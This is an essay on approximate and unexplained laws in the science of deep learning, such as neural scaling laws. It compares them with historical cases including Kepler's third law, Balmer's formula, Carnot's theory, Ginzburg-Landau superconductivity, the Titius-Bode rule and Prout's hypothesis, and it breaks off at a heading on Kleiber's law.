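# Approximate and unexplained theories in the early science of deep learning

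## What is an approximate, unexplained theory?

An approximate theory gives nearly correct numbers within a limited range, and its users know or expect that it fails outside that range. An unexplained theory makes correct predictions, but no one can explain why they are correct. Many sciences have relied on theories with one or both of these properties. Deep learning, the branch of artificial intelligence that trains large neural networks on data, relies on several today.

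The best-known example comes from language models, networks that learn to predict the next word of a text. A model's test loss is its average error on text that was not in its training data. When developers make a model larger and give it more data, the test loss falls along a power law, a relation of the form y = ax^b, which is a straight line when both axes are logarithmic. If the exponent b were −0.1, each doubling of the model would cut the loss by about 7%, whatever the model's size. Nguyen, in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, points out that these "scaling laws" hold over many orders of magnitude, so researchers can forecast the final loss of a large training run before they pay for it. He adds that researchers are still revising the exact form of the laws. The cause is also unsettled. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*,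 review several possible causes, including the geometry of the data and power laws already present in the task, and conclude that no framework can yet predict the exponent reliably from the data and the network's design.

### Inexact and unexplained

Being approximate and being unexplained are separate faults, and a law can have either without the other. People tend to raise both at once when they talk about such a law.

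The ideal gas law, PV = nRT, is approximate but explained. It relates the pressure P and volume V of a gas to its temperature T, where n is the amount of gas and R is a constant. No real gas obeys it exactly, but as Simon and colleagues recall, physicists can derive it in the limit of infinitely many particles, and it accurately describes ordinary, finite amounts of gas. Newton's mechanics contained a relation that was exact but unexplained. The mass that makes a body hard to push equals the mass that gravity acts on, as far as anyone has been able to measure, and nothing in Newton's theory requires them to be equal.

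Neural networks provide examples of the other two combinations. In an idealised kind of training, a certain difference between the weights of neighbouring layers stays constant throughout. Theorists have traced this to symmetries in how the network is built, so the law is both exact and explained. The neural feature ansatz (an ansatz is an educated guess at a formula) is approximate and unexplained. It relates the first-layer weights of a trained network to how strongly the output responds to changes in the input. Simon and colleagues call it heuristic and inexact, though they find some of its predictions strikingly accurate, and they know of only partial explanations for it.

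An explanation lets people predict where a law will fail, though it does not make the law more accurate. The usual explanation of the gas law treats molecules as points that do not attract one another, so a physicist can predict that the law will fail when the gas is dense enough for the molecules' size and attraction to matter. Users of a scaling law cannot make this kind of prediction. Its range of validity, meaning the conditions under which someone has shown it to hold, is just the range that people have tried.

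A theory with a derivation can also count as unexplained if the derivation assumes something false. Much of the mathematics of neural networks concerns networks of infinite width, which have infinitely many units in each layer. In one version of this limit, training becomes kernel regression, which theorists can solve. Kernel regression makes predictions using a weighted sum of fixed similarities to the training examples. Real networks have finite width, so if a formula derived for infinite width matches the behavior of a real network, the derivation alone does not explain why.

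The gas law also makes a false assumption, that there are infinitely many particles, but physicists can calculate the resulting error. Random fluctuations in a gas of N molecules shrink roughly as 1/√N, which is about three parts in a trillion for 10²³ molecules. Theorists have begun to compute similar corrections for networks. This practice reflects a general belief that real networks are noisy, finite approximations to infinite ones. Simon and colleagues call this belief the Discretization Hypothesis and say that nobody has yet made it precise or proved it.

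### Laws, fitted equations and derivations

Gases also show how an empirical law differs from a phenomenological theory. Boyle measured air and found that pressure times volume stays about constant at a fixed temperature. This is an empirical law, a quantitative relation between measured quantities that rests on observation rather than derivation. Van der Waals later wrote (P + an²/V²)(V − nb) = nRT. This is a phenomenological theory, a set of equations for large-scale behaviour with constants fitted to data. Van der Waals did have molecules in mind, with a standing for their attraction and b for the room they take up, but both constants still have to be fitted to measurements of each gas.

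A first-principles derivation deduces the law from the basic rules of the system. For a neural network, those are the architecture (the layout of its calculations), the data, the loss and the training rule. A mechanistic explanation describes how the parts of a system and their interactions produce the regularity, and it can use less mathematics. For example, "molecules squeezed into half the space hit the walls twice as often" is a mechanistic explanation of Boyle's law, but not a derivation of it.

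The philosopher Nancy Cartwright argued in *How the Laws of Physics Lie* (1983) that phenomenological laws describe what happens in the world, while fundamental laws are false if read as statements of fact. For example, Newton's law of gravitation gives the force between two bodies, but if the bodies also carry electric charge, the force between them is different, so the law as written is false of them. Adding "provided no other force acts" makes the law true, but it then covers very little and no longer explains much.

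In *The Truth Doesn't Explain Much*, an essay from the same book, Cartwright discusses Snell's law, by which the sines of the angles at which light enters and leaves a surface have a fixed ratio for any two media. Her optics textbook states the law without qualification on page 21. Some 500 pages later, it derives the law from electromagnetic theory and explains that it holds only for isotropic media, those whose optical properties are the same in every direction. Other media generally produce two refracted rays. Cartwright says most media are anisotropic, so the law isn't true even "for the most part". Physicists keep it because they can explain how light behaves in a nearly isotropic medium by using the ideal case. Cartwright therefore separates explaining the world from describing it, and holds that a law can be good for one without being good for the other.

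In The Philosophers' Magazine's *How the Laws of Physics Still Lie*, Cartwright's interviewer objects that Newton brought Kepler's planets and Galileo's falling bodies under one set of laws, and would hardly have done so without looking for an order behind both. Cartwright replies that one should look for what is right, which will sometimes be a unified theory and sometimes not. For her the issue is "how big an induction you want to make". She trusts a law across the kinds of situation where models built on it have worked, and regards anything wider as a leap of faith. One can reject her view of fundamental laws and still accept that rule, and it is sensible for anyone who has a scaling law and is about to train a model larger than any before it.

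### Data and phenomena

The distinction between data and phenomena in *Saving the Phenomena* (Bogen and Woodward, 1988) helps clarify what a theory of training should explain. To find the melting point of lead, one takes many thermometer readings, which scatter because each depends on the purity of the sample, the workings of the thermometer and the moment at which the observer notices the melting. One then computes their mean and standard error, and reports something like 327.5 ± 0.1 °C. The readings are data, and the melting point is a phenomenon inferred from them. A theory of molecular structure can explain why lead melts near 327 °C, but not why one particular reading came out a little high.

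Different procedures can also detect the same phenomenon. In 1973 physicists detected weak neutral currents, an effect of one of the four fundamental forces, at two laboratories. At CERN the evidence was roughly 100 bubble-chamber photographs out of 290,000. At NAL, in the United States, it was 8 of about 330 records from electronic detectors, a quite different sort of data. Bogen and Woodward say that one should suspect an artefact when an effect appears in only one very specialised body of data. They admit that the distinction between data and phenomena has borderline cases, and *Data and phenomena* (Woodward, 2011) later restated it in answer to critics.

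The distinction between data and phenomena applies easily to deep learning. The test loss of a single training run is a piece of data, and it depends on the random numbers that set the initial weights, the order of the examples and details of the code. The straight line through the final losses of many runs is the phenomenon. A theory of scaling should explain the line and its slope, not the third decimal of one run's loss. The warning about artefacts also applies, since Nguyen notes that different implementations of the same learning algorithm can perform quite differently. A regularity seen in only one code base is therefore not yet well established as a law.

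### How a network trains

A neural network is a function f(x; θ). It takes an input x, such as an image or a stretch of text turned into numbers, and computes an output through a chain of simple linear and nonlinear steps. The parameters θ, often called weights, are the adjustable numbers in those steps, and large models have hundreds of billions of them. The loss measures how far the network's outputs lie from the desired ones. In its basic form, training starts from random parameters and repeats one rule:

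new parameters = old parameters − learning rate × gradient of the loss

The gradient is a list that gives, for each parameter, how fast the loss rises as that parameter increases. The learning rate sets how far each step moves the parameters.

Suppose a model has a single weight w and predicts wx, and the training data consist of one example, x = 2, with the right answer 6. The loss is (2w − 6)². At w = 1 the loss is 16 and the slope is −16. With a learning rate of 0.05, the weight moves to 1.8 and the loss drops to 5.76. With a learning rate of 0.3, the weight jumps to 5.8, well past the best value of 3, and the loss rises to 31.36. The largest safe step depends on the curvature of the loss, which is the rate at which its slope changes. When a model has many parameters, the curvature can differ by direction, and the largest curvature in any direction is called the sharpness (formally, the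 largest eigenvalue of the matrix of second derivatives).

Researchers want a network to perform well on data it did not train on, which is called generalisation. A network could reach a low loss on the training data by memorising the examples, so researchers keep back some test data and measure the loss there. The update rule does not use the test data, which is a large part of why generalisation needs a theory. Nguyen observes that larger neural networks tend to generalise better, whereas classical statistics suggested that larger and more complex models should generalise worse.

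### Why known rules are not enough

Simon and colleagues stress that nothing about this process is hidden, since anyone who runs the training can record every weight, gradient and loss value. Deep learning differs here from the physics that Cartwright had in mind, because the update rule is the instruction the computer carries out, not an idealised description of training that might turn out false. Theorists introduce false statements later, when they assume infinite width or infinitely small steps to make the mathematics tractable.

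A slightly larger toy model shows how far one can get from the rules alone. Give it two weights, so that it predicts abx, and let g be the slope of the loss with respect to the product ab. Then the slope for a is bg and the slope for b is ag, and one step with learning rate η takes a to a − ηbg and b to b − ηag. Each weight's movement already depends on the other weight, and the equations are nonlinear even though the model is only a straight line in x. Still, this case yields a law. Square the two new weights and subtract, and the cross terms cancel:

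new (a² − b²) = old (a² − b²) × (1 − η²g²)

With infinitely small steps, a² − b² never changes. This is the simplest example of the exact, explained conservation laws mentioned earlier. With finite steps, a² − b² drifts by one part in ten thousand per step when η = 0.01 and g = 1. The derivation therefore gives both the ideal law and the size of the error in practice.

Real networks have nonlinear steps between the layers, which the toy model leaves out, and billions of weights whose movements depend on one another. In a real network, g also depends on the whole training set, and this may be the greatest difficulty. Deriving the test loss of a language model would require a mathematical description of human text, and nobody has a simple one. One can run the training instead, but that produces the result of one run, which in Bogen and Woodward's terms is more data. Simon and colleagues conclude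 that the obstacle to a derivation is complexity, not opacity. They expect a mathematical, experimentally tested theory of training to overcome it, and propose to call that theory learning mechanics. Whether the field should look for laws or explanations first is disputed.

Nguyen thinks complexity is only part of the trouble. A large collection of molecules is also complex, but its components have well-defined properties, as an electron has a mass and a spin. The features that a network learns are long lists of numbers with no evident meaning, and it is often unclear whether a behaviour comes from single neurons, the interaction of layers, the training process or the data. This is compatible with the position of Simon and colleagues, because they are discussing the rules and Nguyen is discussing what the rules produce. But the difficulty he describes makes laws harder to find, because researchers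 must first identify the quantities that obey them. Simon and colleagues concede that most large-scale measurements of a network follow no simple law, or do not seem to until they are plotted against the right variable.

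## How did laws without explanations help older sciences?

Johannes Kepler also had to find the right variables. Planets farther from the Sun take longer to orbit it, but the period is not proportional to the distance. In 1618 Kepler found that the square of the period is proportional to the cube of the mean distance. He had no explanation that has lasted. Simon and colleagues put this law, along with those of Boyle, Ohm and Hubble, in the same class as neural scaling laws. Newton eventually explained Kepler's law, and three other cases from physics have a similar history. In each, people used a law or theory for years before anyone could justify it, though not always for the same purpose, and the later explanation showed how far it had been right.

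### Kepler and Newton

Kepler's third law is T² = a³ when the period T is in years and the mean distance a is in units of the Earth's distance from the Sun. Mars has a mean distance of 1.524 units and a period of 1.881 years. The cube of 1.524 is 3.540 and the square of 1.881 is 3.538, and rounding accounts for the difference.

The law was also immediately useful, because periods are easier to measure than distances. Newton's *Phenomena*, the list of observed facts in Book III of his *Principia*, records that all astronomers agreed about the periods, and credits Kepler and Bullialdus with the best work on the sizes of the orbits. The law gives Saturn's distance from its period alone. A period of 29.46 years puts Saturn at 9.54 times the Earth's distance from the Sun, close to the modern value.

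Newton took Kepler's third law as a fact to derive. For circular orbits, the exponents in Kepler's law determine the exponent in the law of gravitation. A body on a circular orbit of radius r and period T needs an acceleration towards the centre of 4π²r/T². If T² = kr³, with the same k for every planet, this acceleration equals 4π²/(kr²), so it weakens as the square of the distance. If the planets had obeyed T² = kr², the same algebra would have given a pull that weakens as 1/r.

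Accounts differ on how much of Newton's theory came from Kepler's laws. In *The Limitations of Machine Learning in Finding the Laws of Nature*, Derman stresses that Newton could not measure the force between masses at various distances and fit a curve to the results. Newton also needed a law of motion, F = ma, to work out how a planet responds to a force. Derman describes both the force law and the law of motion as plucked from Newton's head. Newton described his method differently in a preface that Smeenk and Schliesser quote in *Newton's Principia*. He wrote that one finds the forces from the motions, then derives other phenomena from the forces. The algebra above supports Newton's description for the exponent in the force law, but it assumes the law of motion, and Derman has the better case there.

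The derivation also showed that k equals 4π²/(GM), where M is the mass of the central body and G is the gravitational constant. Newton knew of a second system to which this applied. *The Mathematical Principles* (the *Principia* in English) lists as its first phenomenon that Jupiter's moons obey the same proportion around Jupiter. Jupiter's moon Callisto orbits at 0.012585 astronomical units and takes 0.045692 years. Its a³/T² is therefore 0.000955, compared with 1 for the planets, so Jupiter has about 1/1,047 of the Sun's mass. Kepler's law doesn't include mass, so nobody could have got this result from the law alone.

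Kepler's third law needs a small correction because each planet also pulls on the Sun, so both bodies circle their common centre of mass. For a planet of mass m and a Sun of mass M, a³/T² equals 1 + m/M, where Kepler had exactly 1 for every planet. The extra term is far too small to notice for Mars, but for Jupiter it is about 0.1%, so Jupiter completes its orbit about two days sooner than a body of negligible mass would at the same distance. The usual rounded figures for Jupiter are 5.203 astronomical units and 11.862 years. The cube of the distance is 140.9 and the square of the period is 140.7, although rounding and the pull of the other planets also affect a difference this small.

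Newton's fourth rule of reasoning was to treat propositions drawn from phenomena as "accurately or very nearly true" until new phenomena made them more accurate or revealed exceptions. Kepler's third law turned out to be very nearly true. Newton did not need it to be exact to derive the gravitational force, which he could then use to calculate the law's error.

### Balmer and Bohr

Glowing hydrogen emits light at a few sharp wavelengths, called spectral lines. By the 1880s Ångström had measured four of them very precisely. In 1885 Balmer, in *Note on the Spectral Lines of Hydrogen*, looked for a common factor and found that the four wavelengths equal 364.56 nanometres (nm) times 9/5, 4/3, 25/21 and 9/8. These fractions look irregular until one writes 4/3 as 16/12 and 9/8 as 36/32. Then the numerators are the squares of 3, 4, 5 and 6, and each denominator is smaller by 4:

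wavelength = 364.56 nm × m²/(m² − 4)

For m = 3 this gives 364.56 × 9/5 = 656.21 nm, which is Ångström's value. The formula matches all four lines to within about one part in 40,000.

Balmer had chosen both the constant and the form of the equation to fit four numbers, so this agreement alone was not strong evidence. Better evidence came from m = 7, for which he calculated 396.97 nm. He knew of no such line, and supposed that either the conditions did not favour it or the formula was not general. His colleague Hagenbach then told him that Vogel and Huggins had measured this line and several more, some of them in light from white stars. For m = 11, the last line in the comparison, the formula gives 377.02 nm, and Huggins had measured 376.75 nm. The calculated values were usually a little high, but Balmer pointed out that observers also disagreed with one another.

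Balmer's second extension was less successful. He suspected that the 4 in his formula was really n² with n = 2, and proposed m²/(m² − n²) with the same constant for other whole numbers n. No one had seen lines for n = 3 or 4. With that constant, the first line for n = 3 would be at 364.56 × 16/7 = 833 nm, but the real line is near 1,875 nm. Balmer had the right pattern of whole numbers, but he had no way to know that the constant changes with n.

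The formula had no physical explanation for 28 years, and Balmer, as the Linda Hall Library notes, died in 1898 without seeing one. Bohr (1913), in *On the Constitution of Atoms and Molecules*, supplied it. He took a hydrogen atom to be a single electron circling a nucleus. By the ordinary laws of electricity such an electron should radiate continuously and spiral inwards. Bohr assumed instead that it can stay in certain orbits, numbered τ = 1, 2, 3 and so on, without radiating. It emits light only when it passes from one orbit to another, and the frequency of the light is the energy difference divided by Planck's constant h. The energy needed to remove the electron from orbit τ is 2π²mₑe⁴/(τ²h²), where mₑ and e are the electron's mass and charge. The frequencies are therefore

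ν = K (1/τ₂² − 1/τ₁²), with K = 2π²mₑe⁴/h³

With τ₂ = 2 this is Balmer's formula, written for frequency instead of wavelength. Balmer's 364.56 nm corresponds to 4c/K, where c is the speed of light, so his measurements fix K at about 3.29 × 10¹⁵ per second. Bohr could now calculate K without using any spectral line. He used the best available values for the electron's charge, its charge-to-mass ratio and Planck's constant, and got 3.1 × 10¹⁵ per second.

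Bohr obtained the mass from the charge, so K varies as the fifth power of the charge, e. An error of little more than 1% in e could therefore explain the whole 6% gap, though the gap is much larger than Balmer's one part in 40,000. Modern values of the constants give 3.29 × 10¹⁵ from the same expression.

The match in K was much better evidence for Bohr's theory than the match in the pattern, because he had partly taken the pattern from Balmer. In the more careful version of his argument, Bohr left open how the energy depends on τ and observed that only one choice gives a formula of Balmer's form. He fixed the one remaining unknown number by requiring that, for very large orbits, the frequency of the light match the frequency of the electron's revolution, as ordinary electrodynamics says. He then had nothing left to adjust, so nothing guaranteed that K would match the measured value.

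Bohr's theory also corrected and extended the formula. It gave the right constant for other values of n, which accounted for infrared lines that Paschen had observed in 1908. Bohr expected further series for n = 1, 4 and 5. According to Spectroscopy, Brackett found the series for n = 4 in 1922 and Pfund found the one for n = 5 in 1924. The theory also explained why astronomers had recorded 33 of Balmer's lines in starlight while experimenters with vacuum tubes had never seen more than 12. The orbits grow as τ², and an atom has room for the largest only in a very thin gas.

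A further correction came from helium. Others had attributed some disputed spectral lines to hydrogen, but Bohr attributed them to helium atoms with one electron left. His formula made the constant for this ion exactly four times the one for hydrogen. *The spectrum of He+ as a proving ground for Bohr's model* (AIP, 2026) describes how Fowler objected that the measured ratio was 4.0016. Bohr replied that he had treated the nucleus as fixed, and that letting it move changes the ratio to 4.00163. Newton's theory makes the same correction for Jupiter, with the Sun in place of the nucleus.

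Bohr's theory was itself unexplained. He wrote that there could be no question of a mechanical foundation for his calculations, and physicists had none until they developed quantum mechanics between 1925 and 1927. But his theory left less to explain. Balmer's constant was no longer a separate fact about hydrogen, and one set of strange assumptions accounted for both hydrogen and ionised helium.

### Carnot and the false theory of heat

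Unlike Kepler and Balmer, who had laws with no explanation, Sadi Carnot had a false explanation. In 1824 he asked how much work an engine can get from a given amount of heat. Engineers had been building steam engines for more than a century without a general answer, and many physicists thought that heat was a fluid, caloric, which nobody could create or destroy. Carnot accepted this theory and argued that an engine does work because caloric falls from a hot body to a cold one, much as falling water drives a mill wheel. The engine uses up none of the caloric, just as the mill uses up none of the water.

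From this he concluded that the maximum work per unit of heat depends only on the temperatures of the hot and cold bodies, whether the engine runs on steam, alcohol or mercury vapour. Norton (2021) sets out the proof in *How Analogy Helped Create the New Science of Thermodynamics*. It starts from an ideal engine that can also run backwards, using work to lift caloric from cold to hot. Suppose this engine produces 10 units of work for every 100 units of caloric that fall, and a better one produces 12. The better engine could then run forwards and use 10 of its 12 units to drive the ideal engine backwards. All the caloric would return to the hot body, leaving 2 units of work created from nothing. Carnot held that to be impossible, so no engine can produce more work per unit of heat than a reversible one.

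The premise about caloric is wrong. An engine turns part of its heat into work, so less heat reaches the cold end than left the hot end. Early engines converted so little that the loss was hardly measurable. The argument can be repeated with this loss included and with heat and work counted in the same units. The better engine takes 100 units from the hot body, does 12 units of work and passes 88 to the cold body. The ideal engine, running backwards, uses 10 units of work to take 90 from the cold body and return 100 to the hot one. The hot body ends as it began, the cold body has lost 2 units of heat, and 2 units of work have been gained.

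This outcome does not violate the conservation of energy. Ruling it out requires another principle, that no device can turn heat from a single body into work without some other change. This is one form of the second law of thermodynamics, and Norton reports that Thomson (later Lord Kelvin) found he had to add such a law once he allowed heat to turn into work. Carnot's conclusion therefore survived the loss of one of its premises. Most of the proof couples two engines so that their effects cancel except for a small surplus, and this step works whatever heat is. The theory of heat affects only how the surplus is described, and physicists had reason to reject such a surplus under either description.

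Norton goes further and calls the conservation of caloric a fortunate error. Someone who already knew that heat can become work would naturally suppose that the best engine converts all its heat to work, and might see no need for a cold body. Carnot thought heat was a fluid that could not be used up, so his theory included a cold body from the start to receive the fluid leaving the engine.

The corrected theory also gave the maximum fraction of heat that an engine can convert into work, which is 1 − T(cold)/T(hot), with temperatures measured from absolute zero. Carnot could not say whether heat falling from 100 °C to 50 °C yields more or less work than heat falling from 50 °C to 0 °C. The formula gives a maximum of 13.4% for the upper range and 15.5% for the lower one.

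Engineers could take practical advice from Carnot's result without settling what heat is. They could widen the engine's range of temperatures, avoid letting heat jump across large temperature differences inside it, and stop searching for a fluid that would beat the limit. Few did so at first because few had read the book. Thurston, who edited Carnot and Thomson's *Reflections on the motive power of heat*, writes that it escaped notice until Clapeyron took it up. *Reflections of Sadi Carnot* (2025) recounts that Clapeyron did this in 1834 and used the theory to derive a new equation relating the temperature and pressure of a liquid in equilibrium with its vapour. Clausius later modified the equation, which is still in use. From 1850 he also split Carnot's principle in two and rejected only the part about the conservation of heat.

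Carnot may have corrected his own theory before others did. In notes that his brother published long after his death in 1832, Carnot treated heat as convertible into work and estimated how much work a given amount of heat yields. Thurston compares this estimate with a similar one that Mayer obtained a decade later. Mayer's figure was about 15% too low.

### Ginzburg, Landau and Abrikosov

The fourth case concerns a theory whose users found something in it that its makers had set aside. A superconductor is a material that, below a critical temperature, conducts electricity without resistance and can expel a magnetic field. In 1950 Vitalii Ginzburg and Lev Landau wrote equations for this state without knowing what the electrons were doing. They adapted Landau's general theory of phase transitions, in which some quantity is zero on one side of the transition and grows on the other. For superconductors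 they called it ψ and gave it the form of a wave function. The simplest part of the energy is

energy = a|ψ|² + (b/2)|ψ|⁴

Here b is positive, and a changes sign at the critical temperature. Above that temperature, a is positive and the energy is lowest at ψ = 0, which describes the normal metal. Below it, a is negative and the energy is lowest at |ψ|² = −a/b. Other terms account for the magnetic field and for the energy added when ψ varies from place to place. Like van der Waals's equation, this is a phenomenological theory.

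The theory soon failed an experimental test, as Alexei Abrikosov recounts in his Nobel lecture, *Type II Superconductors and the Vortex Lattice* (2003). His friend Nikolay Zavaritskii measured the magnetic field that destroys superconductivity in thin metal films, and the results agreed perfectly with the theory. But Zavaritskii's superior, Alexander Shalnikov, said that films prepared at room temperature probably consisted of small droplets, and recommended preparing them on glass kept at the temperature of liquid helium. The better films Zavaritskii made this way did not fit the theory.

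Abrikosov and Zavaritskii kept the equations and looked for a case that Ginzburg and Landau had not worked out. In suitable units the equations depend on a single number, κ, which is essentially the ratio of how far a magnetic field penetrates the superconductor to the distance over which ψ recovers from a disturbance. The known superconductors had very small κ, so Ginzburg and Landau calculated only for that limit. They had noticed that for large κ the boundary between normal and superconducting regions would have negative energy, but they did not pursue that case because it contradicted what physicists had seen in ordinary superconductors.

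Abrikosov found that the theory's predictions for thin films changed when κ exceeded 1/√2, about 0.71, and that the changed predictions matched Zavaritskii's new data. Europhysics News (2004) dates the result to 1952. The two men concluded that there was a second group of superconductors, now called type II.

Abrikosov then found that between a lower and an upper critical field, the magnetic field passes through a thick piece of such a material along many thin lines, called vortices. Boundaries with negative energy lower the total energy, so letting the field in this way takes less energy than excluding it. Each vortex carries the same amount of magnetic flux, and together they form a regular lattice. He derived this in 1953, but Landau disagreed with the idea, and Abrikosov did not publish it until 1957.

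Abrikosov's theory explained some measurements that already existed, rather than predicting them. Zavaritskii had measured the films before Abrikosov had a theory for them, and the data on thick samples were older still. De Haas and Casimir-Jonker found two critical fields in superconducting alloys in 1935 and attributed them to uneven samples. Lev Shubnikov's group made more uniform samples, confirmed their uniformity with X-rays at room temperature and still found a gradual transition. Lacking another explanation, they supposed in 1937 that the alloy must separate at lower temperatures. Two decades later, Abrikosov compared his magnetisation curves with Shubnikov's data on lead-thallium alloys and found a very good fit. His equations allowed him to recognise the gradual transition as a real property of superconducting alloys, where experimenters had seen a flaw in their samples.

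The vortex lattice was predicted before anyone observed it. Many experimenters doubted it even after useful type II alloys were discovered in the early 1960s. They changed their minds after Cribier and colleagues detected the lattice by neutron diffraction in 1964 and Essmann and Träuble photographed it in 1967.

In 1957 Bardeen, Cooper and Schrieffer (BCS) showed how electrons in a superconductor form pairs. In 1959 Lev Gor'kov explained the Ginzburg-Landau equations by deriving them from BCS theory. He showed that ψ describes the electron pairs, so the charge in the equations is twice the electron's, where Ginzburg and Landau had used the charge of a single electron. He also showed that the equations are a limiting case of BCS theory and hold near the critical temperature. Neither result overturned the division into two types. Abrikosov says that virtually every new superconducting compound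 discovered since the early 1960s belongs to type II.

### Four uses

An unexplained law can give a deeper theory something to derive, as Kepler's law did for Newton's theory. The law must have the right form, but small errors do little harm. Physicists needed Newton's theory to make Kepler's law exact, so they had to work with the approximate version first.

An unexplained law can provide a number that a new theory must reproduce, as Balmer's did for Bohr. This requires a well-measured constant and a theory that cannot adjust it. Matching only the law's mathematical form is much weaker evidence, because theorists often build that form into the theory. The exponent of a neural scaling law could serve as the same kind of test, but only for a theory that calculates the exponent without fitting it to the training runs used to measure it.

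A law can guide practice before anyone can explain it correctly, as Carnot's limit on the efficiency of heat engines did. For this purpose, the conclusion has to be right and the reasons matter less. But engineers in 1824 could not have known which of Carnot's premises would fail, or that his conclusion would hold without it.

An unexplained theory can also lead to new phenomena when someone solves its equations for conditions that nobody has studied, as Abrikosov did. This is the riskiest use, because the equations may fail outside their tested range. Balmer similarly extended his formula to other values of n, and it put a line at less than half its true wavelength.

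All four cases are successes chosen in hindsight. Kepler's contemporaries had to judge his third law without hindsight. *Astronomy and Speculation into the Celestial Harmonies*, part of the book in which he published that law, also lists among its principles that the Creator took the number of planets from the five regular solids.

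## How can a lasting law be told from a coincidence before it is explained?

Kepler believed in his regular-solids model of planetary orbits as well as his third law, but textbooks now teach only the law. Lists of famous laws similarly leave out the regularities that failed. Suppose scientists once had a thousand regularities as convincing as Kepler's, and four of them lasted. Those four would look impressive together, but anyone who trusted a new regularity because of them would usually be wrong.

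A fair estimate would require counting the failures, but textbooks leave out most of them. Three less tidy cases partly make up for this. The Titius-Bode rule failed after making good predictions. Prout's hypothesis failed too, but later turned out to be nearly right. Biologists still argue about Kleiber's law.

### The Titius-Bode rule

Johann Titius published a pattern in the planets' distances from the Sun in 1766, and Johann Bode repeated it in 1772. In astronomical units (AU), where the Earth's distance is 1, the rule is

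distance = 0.4 + 0.3 × 2ⁿ

| n | Body | Rule (AU) | Measured (AU) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −∞ | Mercury | 0.4 | 0.39 |
| 0 | Venus | 0.7 | 0.72 |
| 1 | Earth | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| 2 | Mars | 1.6 | 1.52 |
| 3 | Ceres (found 1801) | 2.8 | 2.77 |
| 4 | Jupiter | 5.2 | 5.20 |
| 5 | Saturn | 10.0 | 9.58 |
| 6 | Uranus (found 1781) | 19.6 | 19.2 |
| 7 | Neptune (found 1846) | 38.8 | 30.1 |

After Uranus was discovered close to the next distance in the series, Bode urged astronomers to look for a planet in the gap at n = 3. Ceres, the largest asteroid, was there, but the rule puts Neptune 29% too far out.

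The two successes were probably not pure luck. Beyond Saturn, each of the rule's distances is almost twice the one before, so a planet placed at random on a logarithmic scale has about a 1 in 17 chance of landing within 2% of one of them, as Uranus did. Ceres came within about 1%, which has about a 1 in 25 chance. Both together would happen by chance about once in 400 tries.

Even if Bode's rule didn't succeed by luck, planets might simply tend to be spaced in roughly equal ratios, with nothing special about 0.4, 0.3 and 2. Equal ratios would put a body between Mars and Jupiter at √(1.52 × 5.20) = 2.81 AU, almost exactly where Bode's rule put Ceres. The idea does less well for Uranus. From Mars to Saturn, counting Ceres, each body is on average 1.85 times as far out as the last, which would put the next one at 17.7 AU.

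Hayes and Tremaine (1997), in *Fitting random stable solar systems to Titius-Bode laws*, compared the real Solar System with simulated ones. They placed nine planets at random between 0.2 and 50 AU and discarded any system in which neighbours were too close for stable orbits. They tried several minimum spacings, kept 4,096 systems for each, and fitted a formula of Bode's type, a + bcⁱ, to each system. With no minimum spacing, the squared error for the real Solar System was a third to a sixth of the average for the random systems. With stricter minimums, the difference largely disappeared.

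This has a simple explanation. If each planet keeps clear a zone that extends a fraction V of its distance from the sun on either side, and the planets are packed as tightly as possible without their zones overlapping, each is (1 + V)/(1 − V) times as far out as the one before. With V = 0.3, that ratio is 1.86. Looser packing gives distances that form only a roughly geometric series, as the real planets' distances do.

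The Solar System stood out again when Hayes and Tremaine allowed one gap and up to three excluded planets in the fit to every system. Its squared error was 10 to 30 times smaller than the average for the random systems. They discount this because earlier astronomers had chosen those exceptions to make the Solar System fit. Mercury's n = −∞ is another such choice, since the natural value, n = −1, would put Mercury at 0.55 AU. Hayes and Tremaine conclude that stable planetary systems tend to be regularly spaced, and that Bode's rule has no significance beyond this.

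*The reliability of the Titius-Bode relation and its implications* (2020) compares real planetary systems around other stars with 900 random ones. It concludes that systems obeying a Titius-Bode relation are not random, and that their planets have influenced one another's positions. This is evidence for regular spacing, but not for Bode's particular numbers.

### Prout's hypothesis

William Prout, an English doctor, argued anonymously in 1815 that the atomic weight of every element is a whole multiple of hydrogen's. He relied on gas densities, since equal volumes of different gases contain equal numbers of molecules. *Prout's hypothesis* (Giunta, 2003) compares the densities Prout used with those other chemists had measured. The measured densities make nitrogen 13.3 times as heavy as hydrogen, oxygen 15.1 times and chlorine 34.0 times, while Prout's make them exactly 14, 16 and 36 times as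 heavy.

He reached his figures by a series of adjustments, shown in the reprint in Le Moyne College's *Elements and Atoms*. He wrongly took air to be a chemical compound of exactly four volumes of nitrogen to one of oxygen, and calculated the densities of both gases from that. Hydrogen was hard to weigh, so he worked out its density from that of ammonia. For chlorine, he supposed that a published measurement of hydrogen chloride was wrong in the same proportion as the earlier ones. The modern ratios are 13.9 for nitrogen, 15.9 for oxygen and 35.2 for chlorine. His adjustments therefore made the nitrogen and oxygen figures more accurate, but moved the chlorine figure from one side of the correct value to the other.

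Better measurements made chlorine a serious problem for the hypothesis. On the scale that chemists later used, with oxygen at exactly 16, its atomic weight is about 35.45, nearly halfway between two whole numbers. Marignac proposed that the basic unit was half a hydrogen atom, and in 1859 Dumas proposed a quarter. Each change made the hypothesis easier to satisfy, because a number can be up to 0.5 from the nearest whole number but at most 0.125 from the nearest multiple of a quarter. In 1860, after some twenty years' work, Jean Stas rejected the hypothesis in *Researches on the Mutual Relations of Atomic Weights*.

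Chlorine was a real exception, but the pattern of near-whole atomic weights was also real and still needed an explanation. Of the 19 elements from helium to calcium, 15 have modern atomic weights within 0.1 of a whole number, while chance would give about four.

Aston explained the exception in *Isotopes and Atomic Weights* in 1920. He used electric and magnetic fields to sort charged atoms by mass, so that each mass left its own line on a photographic plate. Chlorine left lines at 35 and 37 but none at 35.46, its accepted atomic weight. It is a mixture of two isotopes, atoms that behave alike chemically but differ in mass, with about three of the lighter kind to one of the heavier. Stas had very accurately measured the average weight of the mixture, but the simple rule applied to the weight of each isotope.

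Aston found that atomic masses were whole numbers, to within one part in a thousand, for every element he had measured except hydrogen, whose mass was 1.008. Prout's own version is therefore still false, because an atom of chlorine-35 weighs 34.7 times as much as a hydrogen atom, not 35 times.

Explaining away an exception is a good defence of a law only if there is separate evidence for the explanation. In 1860 a defender of Prout could have said, correctly but without evidence, that chlorine must be a mixture. By 1897 chemists had suggested that atomic weights might be averages, but they still had no way to check. A defender of Titius-Bode could similarly say that planets can move a long way after they form, so perhaps Neptune has moved from the 38.8 AU that the law predicts. But in the usual account Neptune moved outwards, so it started even farther from 38.8 AU.

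### Kleiber's law

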